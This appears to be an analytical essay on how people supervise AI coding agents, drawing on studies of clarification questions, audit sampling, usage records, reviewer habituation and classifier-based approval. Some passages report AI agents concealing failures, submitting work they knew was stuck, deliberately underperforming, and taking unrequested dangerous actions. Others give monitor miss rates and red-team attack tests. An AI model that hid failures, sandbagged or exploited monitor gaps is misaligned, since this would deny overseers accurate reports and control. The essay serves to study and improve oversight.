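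The sizes of the rewards determine how often the agent will interrupt people. Without the bonus, asking a question increases the agent's expected reward only if the question has more than a 25 percent chance of concerning a real gap. If the penalty were also 0.3, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent. A developer who trains one agent for everybody is therefore deciding how much a supervisor's time is worth, even though supervisors' workloads differ widely.

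### Giving the job of noticing to another agent

Taylor relied on an assistant, rather than the workers, to mark exceptions. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested a similar division of labor in *Ask or Assume?*, using real software repair tasks with details removed. One agent looked for missing information and another wrote the code. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent that did both jobs.

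*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised study, gives figures that help to interpret this. An agent that could not ask solved 54.8 percent, and one with complete instructions solved 70.4 percent, so the pair recovered almost the whole loss. It asked nothing on 31 percent of the tasks:

| Tasks | Solved by the pair | Solved by an agent that could not ask |
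|---|---|---|
| Where the pair asked nothing | 77% | 78% |
| Where the pair asked | 66% | 44% |

The last figure follows from the others. The pair lost almost nothing by not asking questions on the tasks in the first row, and it asked on tasks where an agent working alone did badly. This is some of the best evidence that an agent can be selective about when to ask, although it comes from one set of tasks and a secondhand account. Another model, Kimi K2.6, asked on 87 percent of the tasks and also solved 69.4 percent overall, so its extra questions apparently took up a person's time without any benefit.

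The earlier *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results. Models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, even though talking to the user improved their results by up to 74 percent. *CONTRA* (2026) argues that Edwards and Schuster's method still leaves the decision to the model's judgment and often misses necessary questions. Its alternative searches broadly for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With the same limit of five questions, this method had the best combination of precision and recall on four coding agents.

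### When the answer arrives

Asking late can waste the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by taking the decision to ask away from the agent. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and then supplied it at a fixed point in the work, in more than 6,000 runs. The missing piece might be the goal, such as what kind of report the user wanted, or an input, such as which data to use. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

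| What was missing | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with software tools | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, short tasks with software tools | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, software repairs | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, software repairs | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

In the short tasks, a correction to the goal had almost no value by the halfway point, because the agent had already built the wrong thing. In the software repairs, even a very late answer helped. The results do not support the claim in the abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer; only the late inputs in the short tasks clearly fit it. Each row is based on 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. For example, the inputs for software repairs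 gave better results after 10 percent of the work than at the start, which is probably chance.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions during simulated office work, with 100 sessions for each model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average after 43 percent of the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but successfully completed fewer sessions, 3 percent compared with 11 percent. All three models are now old, and newer ones may time their questions better.

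These results can be reconciled with Elfeki and colleagues' finding that most gaps are invisible at the start, provided the agent asks about different gaps at different times. It can ask about the purpose of the customer export before writing any code, since the rest of the work depends on the answer. It will learn that two systems are inconsistent about closed accounts only after opening both, but it loses little by asking then.

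### Estimating what a question is worth

The models of when to ask a busy person assume that an agent can estimate its own chance of being wrong. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make that estimate. Their agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then simulates the possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

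One test combined a game of guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness from a patient's conversation with a doctor, worth 10. Others involved choosing flights and shopping online. Across 20 combinations of task, model and cost, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each setting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in the guessing test, the scores were:

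| Cost of each question | Expected-value method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent would have done better by never asking. It asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so with accurate probabilities it would do at least as well, on average, as if it never asked. The loss therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. An agent with this fault would make its least justified interruptions when its supervisor was busiest.

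Dong and colleagues also checked calibration. A well-calibrated agent is right in 80 percent of the cases where it gives its answer an 80 percent probability. The two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals and less so when diagnosing illnesses.

To pick out exceptions for a supervisor, an agent must report lower confidence on the tasks it gets wrong than on those it gets right. Good calibration does not guarantee this. An agent that gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right and reports 90 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its supervisor cannot tell which 100 tasks to check.

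An agent also has to identify what it is unsure about. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, studied agents that fill in a software tool's settings. According to Wang and colleagues, their method separates doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the model's own predictions. Its coverage on ambiguous tasks was 7 to 39 percent higher than that of the comparison methods, and it asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports better results from separating confidence in an action from uncertainty about the request. A single confidence score hides this difference when, for example, an agent is certain that its export code works but does not know which customers belong in the file.

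Asking a question is more valuable when a wrong guess would do more harm, but coding agents do not seem to take enough account of this. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents in OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex vague instructions for 69 kinds of work on running computer systems. The experiment varied how clear the target was and how much damage the action could do, while keeping the safe action the same. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, and signs of greater potential damage affected them only weakly. This is a reason to prefer a fixed rule that agents must stop before deleting data to an instruction to stop when a deletion seems risky.

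### Noticing without telling anyone

Garicano's model leaves out incentives, so its workers have no reason to hide failures. Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo (2015) added incentives in a model that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg summarize. People in that model trade problems and advice in a market, but nobody can see how much anyone else knows or how hard a problem is.

Suppose that problems range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1 and an expert can solve anything below 0.9. If a worker who can solve anything below 0.5 fails at a problem, its difficulty lies between 0.5 and 1, and the expert has an 80 percent chance of solving it. If a worker who can solve anything below 0.8 fails, the expert's chance is only 50 percent. An expert who buys unsolved problems would pay more for the less skilled worker's problem, so the more skilled worker gains by pretending to be less skilled. By contrast, experts who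 sell advice may claim to know more than they do.

Fuchs and colleagues show that when experts can exaggerate what they know, simple one-off trades no longer put knowledge to its best use. Efficiency returns under an arrangement much like a firm, in which the experts own the output and pay the workers partly according to results. The experts then earn less when they don't know the answer, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out that many professional firms work this way.

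An AI agent earns no bonus, but the scores that it receives in training have a comparable effect. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for work that passes a check, 0.3 for an honest report that the agent is stuck, and −1 for a concealed failure that the check catches. If the check catches a share *d* of concealed failures, concealment earns on average

(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*.

That is more than 0.3 when *d* is below 35 percent, and training would then tend to reinforce concealment. If the developer gave 0 instead of −1 for a caught failure, the check would have to catch 70 percent of failures to avoid this. A developer can encourage honest reports by improving the check, raising the penalty, or giving more credit to an agent that admits it could not finish.

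Elfeki and colleagues saw agents fail at this second step. They used another AI model to classify failures to follow the user's intent on database tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 had nobody to ask, 45 percent of these failures were cases where it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. When it could ask, the share fell only to 40 percent. Trinh and colleagues similarly found that Codex with GPT-5.5 often submitted work despite visible errors.

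### What the escalation rate hides

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong. It flags 105 tasks for the supervisor, of which 60 are wrong and 45 are correct. The other 40 errors are among the 895 tasks that the supervisor never sees. The supervisor may still think the agent is good at spotting its mistakes, because more than half of the flagged tasks contain errors.

The escalation rate, 10.5 percent, gives no hint of those 40. Other agents could have the same rate and miss far fewer errors, or far more:

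| Agent | Wrong tasks flagged | Correct tasks flagged | Escalation rate | Errors never shown | Errors expected in an audit of 100 unflagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 60 of 100 | 45 | 10.5% | 40 | 4.5 |
| One that flags well | 95 of 100 | 10 | 10.5% | 5 | 0.6 |
| One that flags at random | about 10 of 100 | about 95 | 10.5% | about 90 | 10 |
| A more capable successor | 40 of 50 | 30 | 7% | 10 | 1.1 |
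| A quieter successor | 40 of 100 | 30 | 7% | 60 | 6.5 |

The last two rows show why a falling rate is ambiguous. In both, the supervisor receives 70 cases instead of 105, and 40 of the 70 contain errors. One successor makes half as many mistakes as the original and reports most of them, while the other makes as many as the original but reports fewer. The supervisor can't tell the two apart from the cases in the queue, even if they judge every case correctly.

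A random audit of unflagged tasks lets a supervisor estimate what share of its mistakes an agent flags. If the supervisor checks 100 of the original agent's 895 unflagged tasks, they should find four or five errors, and the chance of finding none is about 1 percent. Finding four would suggest that about 36 of the unflagged tasks are wrong. Combined with the 60 errors the agent flagged, this would mean it flags about 62 percent of its mistakes.

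One audit gives only a rough estimate. Finding four errors in 100 tasks is consistent with anything from about 10 to 85 errors among the 895. One audit is still usually enough to tell the two successors apart. A supervisor who takes four or more errors as the sign of the quieter one will be right about nine times in ten. The original agent is harder to tell from one that flags at random, because their likely error counts overlap more. The supervisor can narrow the range by combining several weeks of audits, provided nobody has changed the model or its instructions in the meantime.

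The sample has to be random, because the agent is more likely to have already flagged tasks that look suspicious. If some mistakes would do much more harm than others, the supervisor can sample a larger share of the dangerous tasks, as long as they choose randomly within each group. The auditor also has to be able to recognize errors. An auditor who catches only half of them would find about two in 100 and conclude that the agent reports three quarters of its mistakes.

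An operator can also use tests with a known answer. For example, a programmer can remove one necessary fact from each of 50 finished tasks and give them to the agent again. The share of tasks on which the agent asks is a direct estimate of how often it notices that a fact is missing. Giving it the same tasks with nothing removed shows how often it asks unnecessarily. These tests take the programmer little time after the first round, but deliberately removed facts may be easier to notice than facts nobody thought to write down.

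None of this would readily reveal an agent that does less than it could. Suppose an agent completes 16 percent of the graded items in a set of hard tasks under one description, but only 10 percent when the same tasks are described as serving a different purpose. It leaves most items incomplete either way, so a reviewer who saw one unfinished item would have no reason for suspicion. The difference appears only when someone gives the agent matched tasks under both descriptions and compares the completion rates. An operator would need about 500 graded items under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap, and more if several items come from the same task.

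## Records of how people supervise agents in practice

The companies that provide agents have records of how people supervise agents in their own work, including which commands people approve, when they interrupt and how many agents they run at once. Tests do not show this, but they give every agent the same tasks, which makes it possible to count what an agent misses.

Such records are hard to interpret because users choose their own settings and tasks. If programmers who let an agent work without approvals have fewer accidents, the setting may be safer, or they may use it only where little can go wrong. Most of the records also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents. To protect privacy, their researchers had AI models classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

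### Experienced users delegate more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

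More delegation can lead to more interruptions. A programmer who approves every command can redirect the agent by refusing one, so has little need to interrupt. With automatic approval, the programmer can redirect a working agent only by interrupting it.

If this were the whole explanation, and all sessions had the same number of turns, people would interrupt about 1 percent of turns when they approve each action and 21 percent when they don't. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably differ in other ways too. They may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic also suggests that they have learned to recognize when to step in.

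The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared in February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. They may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Many of these users watch the agent and step in without being asked, which departs from pure management by exception. In Garicano's model, the worker starts every contact and the solver does nothing until asked. Watching protects users against an agent that fails to recognize an exception, but it takes time that the model does not include. It also works best with one agent at a time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. The typical user was therefore probably sitting in front of the agent, so the figures are a poor guide to how someone would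 supervise twenty agents.

### What each side stops for

Anthropic also had its AI model sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the agent's own stops. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
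| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Lack of skill is the only reason for asking in Garicano's model, but it hardly appears among the agent's listed reasons for stopping. Nearly half of the stops concerned what the user wanted, and almost a quarter concerned access or permission. This suggests that better AI models will not remove most of the questions. Agents may also rarely recognize when they lack skill.

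The list of interruptions helps show what agents fail to escalate. When a person interrupts to correct a technical mistake, the agent has often missed a chance to ask. About a third of the interruptions were of this kind, although some may have added information the agent had no reason to expect. The list does not include mistakes that nobody noticed.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the agent asked at the right moments. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions are a good sign when results also improve, though here too an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded.

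### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval.

One interpretation is that people are better at judging an agent's plan than its individual commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do and why, and the user usually knows better than the agent what the work is for. The agent may understand a shell command better than the user does. In terms of Ide and Talamàs's model with two kinds of knowledge, reviewing a plan draws on the kind in which the person is stronger.

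But the same gap could arise if people were equally strict about plans and single commands. A plan combines many choices, and people may reject it over one bad choice. If each choice had the same 3 percent chance of rejection as a single command, independently of the others, people would reject 39 percent of plans with 16 choices.

Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet carried it out, and it is a natural way to ask for a revision. Users may ask for plans mainly for difficult or important tasks, where they would be more careful and the plans would be more likely to need changes.

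A rejection rate doesn't measure judgment, because someone who decided by tossing a coin would reject half of all plans, whether good or bad. A fair test would put serious flaws into some plans and, as the experiment with 1,053 testers did, dangerous commands into some permission requests. It would then compare how many of each people caught.

Even if people do judge plans better, approving a plan can't replace checks on individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). A plan to do that would have looked reasonable, but the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

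Users had also changed which requests they received. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The 97 percent approval rate therefore covers only the requests that still reached users. If users had mainly removed harmless requests, the remaining ones should have been more questionable and the approval rate lower. The people least interested in checking had probably stopped seeing requests at all, so the remaining users would look more careful than average.

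Many people responded to frequent requests from the agent by changing the rules so that it asked less often. This reduces the escalation rate without improving the agent.

### Reviewers who see more and more agents' code

Reviewing a finished change to a program takes more work than approving a command, which can take a second. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers became less careful over several months. The study used public records from January to July 2025 on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes by coding agents.

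| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Between the earliest and latest parts of each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22 percent. Between the first and second halves, the approval rate rose by less, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28 percent came to approve less often.

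The agents' changes did not get smaller, so the rise does not simply reflect easier reviews. Approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

In a further check, Yu and colleagues estimated whether each person's approvals rose with the number of reviews they had done or with the date. Approvals rose with the number of reviews and hardly at all with the date. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both increase with every review a person does. They can be separated only because the reviews are unevenly spaced.

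None of these checks measures whether the code improved. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and if the code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

The drop in comments is not strong separate evidence that people were reading less carefully, though Yu and colleagues see it as a sign of that. People have less to comment on when they approve a change. If approving reviews contained no comments and other reviews contained as many as before, the rise in approvals alone would reduce the average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, most of the way to 0.79. Some approving reviews presumably contain comments, so the true effect is smaller.

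The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that reviewers had a growing backlog. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, reviewers with a backlog should spend less time on each check. Even a real decline in scrutiny could therefore be a sensible response to overload, in which case a team would need more reviewers rather than more alert ones.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) reexamined the same reviews. It also found a rise in approvals, but this is not independent confirmation, because the two studies share their data and two authors. The wording of the comments showed no decline. Reviewers used as varied a vocabulary as before, referred to specific code as often, and were about as likely to ask for action. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

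The follow-up also found no clear trend in approvals of human-written code, whereas the first paper had reported a fall. The comparison still suggests, though less strongly, that the change was specific to agents' code.

Reviewers seem to approve more of agents' code as they see more of it, but nobody can yet tell from these records whether they should, because the records don't include how many approved changes later caused problems. A team could collect this figure for its own projects and compare each reviewer's early approvals with later ones. If the share of approved changes that cause problems stays flat or falls as the approval rate rises, the extra trust was probably justified.

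### A machine layer between the agent and the person

Claude Code's auto mode puts software between the agent and the person, much like an extra layer in Garicano's hierarchy. According to Anthropic, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, pass automatically. Edits to files inside the project also pass, because the user can review and undo them later. The user can also write narrow rules that allow particular commands. A classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands, requests to outside services, changes to files outside the project, and attempts to start more agents.

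The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning about it. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own proposal.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
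| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

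In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Better technical knowledge would not correct this error, and stored permissions present the same difficulty.

### When the software calls a person

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which five are dangerous. At these error rates, the classifier blocks about 40 harmless actions and four dangerous ones. If a person had to review every blocked action, about nine in ten would be false alarms, and the person might well get used to approving them.

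Auto mode asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no screen for asking the user at that point, it ends the run. Until then, a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt instead of an interruption.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to get 20 false blocks. Three in a row would almost never happen if false alarms were independent. When an agent does get three blocks in a row, either it keeps trying something it shouldn't do or the task requires something the classifier blocks, and a person can help in both cases.

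The software counts the blocks, so this rule does not rely on the agent to recognize that it is in trouble. But if the classifier misses a dangerous action, the software does not count it, and the person never hears about it.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier using results from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic reported in August that the share of attacks the classifier missed had fallen from 12 to 7 percent. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to mislead Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. These tests differ from the one with 52 real cases, so these results do not show how far the 17 percent has fallen.

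Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the system did not flag, so it favors auto mode only if the system flags both kinds of session at similar rates. If it instead flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, 10,000 sessions of each kind would include about six flagged sessions with such an action under manual approval and seven in auto mode.

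### How teams divide the decisions

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes several of Anthropic's customers, including Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Nuro had started to build its own approval layer, in which a small AI model approved about 90 percent of the agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person through the company's chat system. This was closer to ordinary management by exception than auto mode is, because the person received each exception directly. The engineer who built it dropped the project when auto mode appeared.

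At the software company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could explain this figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, they would produce a block in about 10 percent of sessions if each session contained 26 actions.

The cases where customers still approve actions themselves are more informative. The Nuro engineer goes back to approving each action when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. A Gusto engineer checks every action by hand when working directly on the systems that Gusto's customers use. All three keep control where a mistake affects other people and may be hard to undo, roughly as Aghion and Tirole's model implies they should.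 The vendor selected these satisfied customers, so their accounts show how some teams divide decisions but not how often the arrangement fails.

### People with many agents

Most people still supervise few agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many Codex agents each user ran at the same time during a week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7 percent of users never ran more than one, and 28.6 percent ran five or more at some point.

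These figures are weekly peaks, and they count any overlap of more than 30 seconds. Someone who briefly ran five tasks at once, one time that week, is counted as a user with five agents. Running times give a better idea of normal use. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee ran agents for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, agents worked about 71 hours on an average day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

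That is far below the span of 50 in the worked example of Garicano's identity and closer to the three to five sessions that OpenAI's engineers described as comfortable. But Johnston and colleagues measured how many agents people chose to run, not how many they could supervise well. Some users may have had no more work to delegate, while others may have started more agents than they could follow.

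Heavy users also prepare instructions that agents can reuse. In the same week, 96 percent of Codex users at OpenAI used at least one "skill", a stored set of instructions for a type of task, compared with 30 percent of users in other organizations. Like stored answers, skills can reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask, but they may mislead it when a new case differs from the ones they were written for.

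*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own employees, reports that by August 2026 the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even in non-technical jobs, reading everything the agents wrote would have taken half the work week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents and, as Wang and colleagues note, to sort the agents' competing requests. These tools were condensers of the kind Simon recommended, but employees had to spend time building and maintaining them.

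*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for people caused 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at the company. The median employee was also spending 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, which presumably left less time to answer agents.

This waiting may not be a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In Ide and Talamàs's model, computing power is abundant and human time is scarce, so idle agents are a normal result. The company may lose nothing if four agents with speculative drafts wait until tomorrow, but it may lose a great deal if an agent repairing a failed payment system waits for an hour. A useful record would therefore weight each delay by how urgently somebody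 needs the result.

The study also found that junior posts fell from 27 percent of Anthropic's technical hiring in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, according to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Anthropic had not stopped hiring, since it tripled in size over the past year. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. If other firms do the same, fewer people will learn the routine work before they have to supervise it.

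### Changing the threshold when staff are short

One example outside programming is the restaurant booking company OpenTable, which uses AI agents to answer customers and has rules for when an agent should pass a conversation to a person. Wang and colleagues report that the company can adjust the thresholds in these rules when staffing is tight.

Based on their queueing model, Wang and Rachev recommend that agents pass fewer questions to people at busy times. Suppose an agent normally passes a question to a person when it is less than 80 percent sure of the answer, and the company lowers that limit to 60 percent on a busy evening. A customer whose question the agent is 70 percent sure about then gets the agent's answer instead of a person's. If the agent's estimates are accurate, three in ten such answers will be wrong, but the harder questions will reach a person sooner.

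The trade-off is reasonable for a question about opening hours. It is harder to defend for a disputed charge, where the customer's right to a careful answer does not depend on how many staff are at work. A company could keep a fixed threshold for such cases and adjust it only for others. It would also have to record every threshold change, because the escalation rate would fall whenever staff were short, and managers could otherwise mistake the drop for better agent performance.

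### Guidance on human oversight

After an international meeting on AI safety that Singapore organized in May 2026, contributors from 13 countries published guidance on managing the risks of agents. They wrote that people cannot approve every step of a long task, so operators should define in advance which points need a human decision, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Operators can combine approval before an action with live monitoring, batch review and checks by other AI systems. They can require fewer approvals as agents prove reliable.

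Singapore's government framework lists four things that should trigger a request to a person: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits the user has set. Only unusual behavior is an exception in Taylor's sense. An irreversible action, for example, may be routine, like the deletions that Garicano's model would leave at the lowest level.

Requiring agents to get a person's approval for irreversible actions need not produce many requests. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions on its public interface for developers were irreversible. At that rate, ten agents that each take 500 actions a day would make about 40 requests, which a person spending three minutes on each could review in two hours. The rate varies widely between agents, however, and one that writes to customers may take an irreversible action every few minutes.

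The advice to relax approvals as agents prove reliable is harder to apply, because the operator first has to establish their reliability. Suppose the standard is fewer than one dangerous action in 1,000. If a reviewer who catches every dangerous action checks 3,000 actions and finds none, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that the agent meets the standard. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the same result is consistent with a rate of about seven in 1,000. An operator who relaxes approvals because past actions were approved therefore needs to know what share of planted errors the reviewers catch, and needs a new record whenever the model changes.
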